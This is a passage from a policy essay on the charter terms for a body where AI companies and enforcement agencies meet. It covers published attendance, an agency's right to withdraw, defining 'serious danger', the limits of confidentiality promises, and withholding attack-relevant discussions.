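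4. **Published attendance.** The body publishes who attended each meeting, for whom they work, what they discussed, and any formal objection that the agency made.
5. **Right to withdraw.** The agency may leave at any time without the body's consent. Leaving does not affect its legal powers or its right to keep what it has learned.

The term on endorsement will need regular enforcement, because companies and officials have reasons to reassure the public together. CNA reports that after the meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that its AI task force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent cryptographic discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be right, but if it is wrong, an agency that had joined such a statement would find it awkward to accuse a company of playing down the danger. An enforcer with a nonvoting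 seat should therefore issue its own statements.

The charter should give examples of "serious danger", or companies and officials will argue about its meaning during an emergency. The examples could include an agent that enters an outside system without permission, the theft of a model, and a test showing that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon. The charter should also allow for dangers its drafters did not foresee. Some companies will say less because of this provision, but they would have more reason to feel misled if an agency promised confidentiality and then had to break it.

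Use protection will be worth less to AI companies than to airlines, because an agency can make promises only about its own conduct. If the FTC agreed not to penalise a company for a fault it volunteered, the European Commission and California's attorney general could still do so if they found out. The enforcers could try to agree on common terms, although some of their laws may not allow it. The charter should at least name the agencies that are bound, so that nobody speaks freely in the mistaken belief that all of them are.

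When the body publishes records of who attended its meetings, it has to withhold discussions that would help an attacker. For those sessions, it could publish the attendees' names, the general subject and the reason for closing the session, then release the rest once the company has fixed the flaw discussed. The records should attribute the agency's objections to it by name, unlike the Coalition for Health AI's working-group summaries, which are anonymous.

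The right to withdraw gives the agency some influence, since companies that have advertised its presence will not want to explain its departure. A threat to leave is more credible if the agency has its own inspectors and doesn't depend on the body for information. If it leaves, it should publish its reasons the same day, to avoid the differing explanations that followed the two officials' exit from the health coalition's board.
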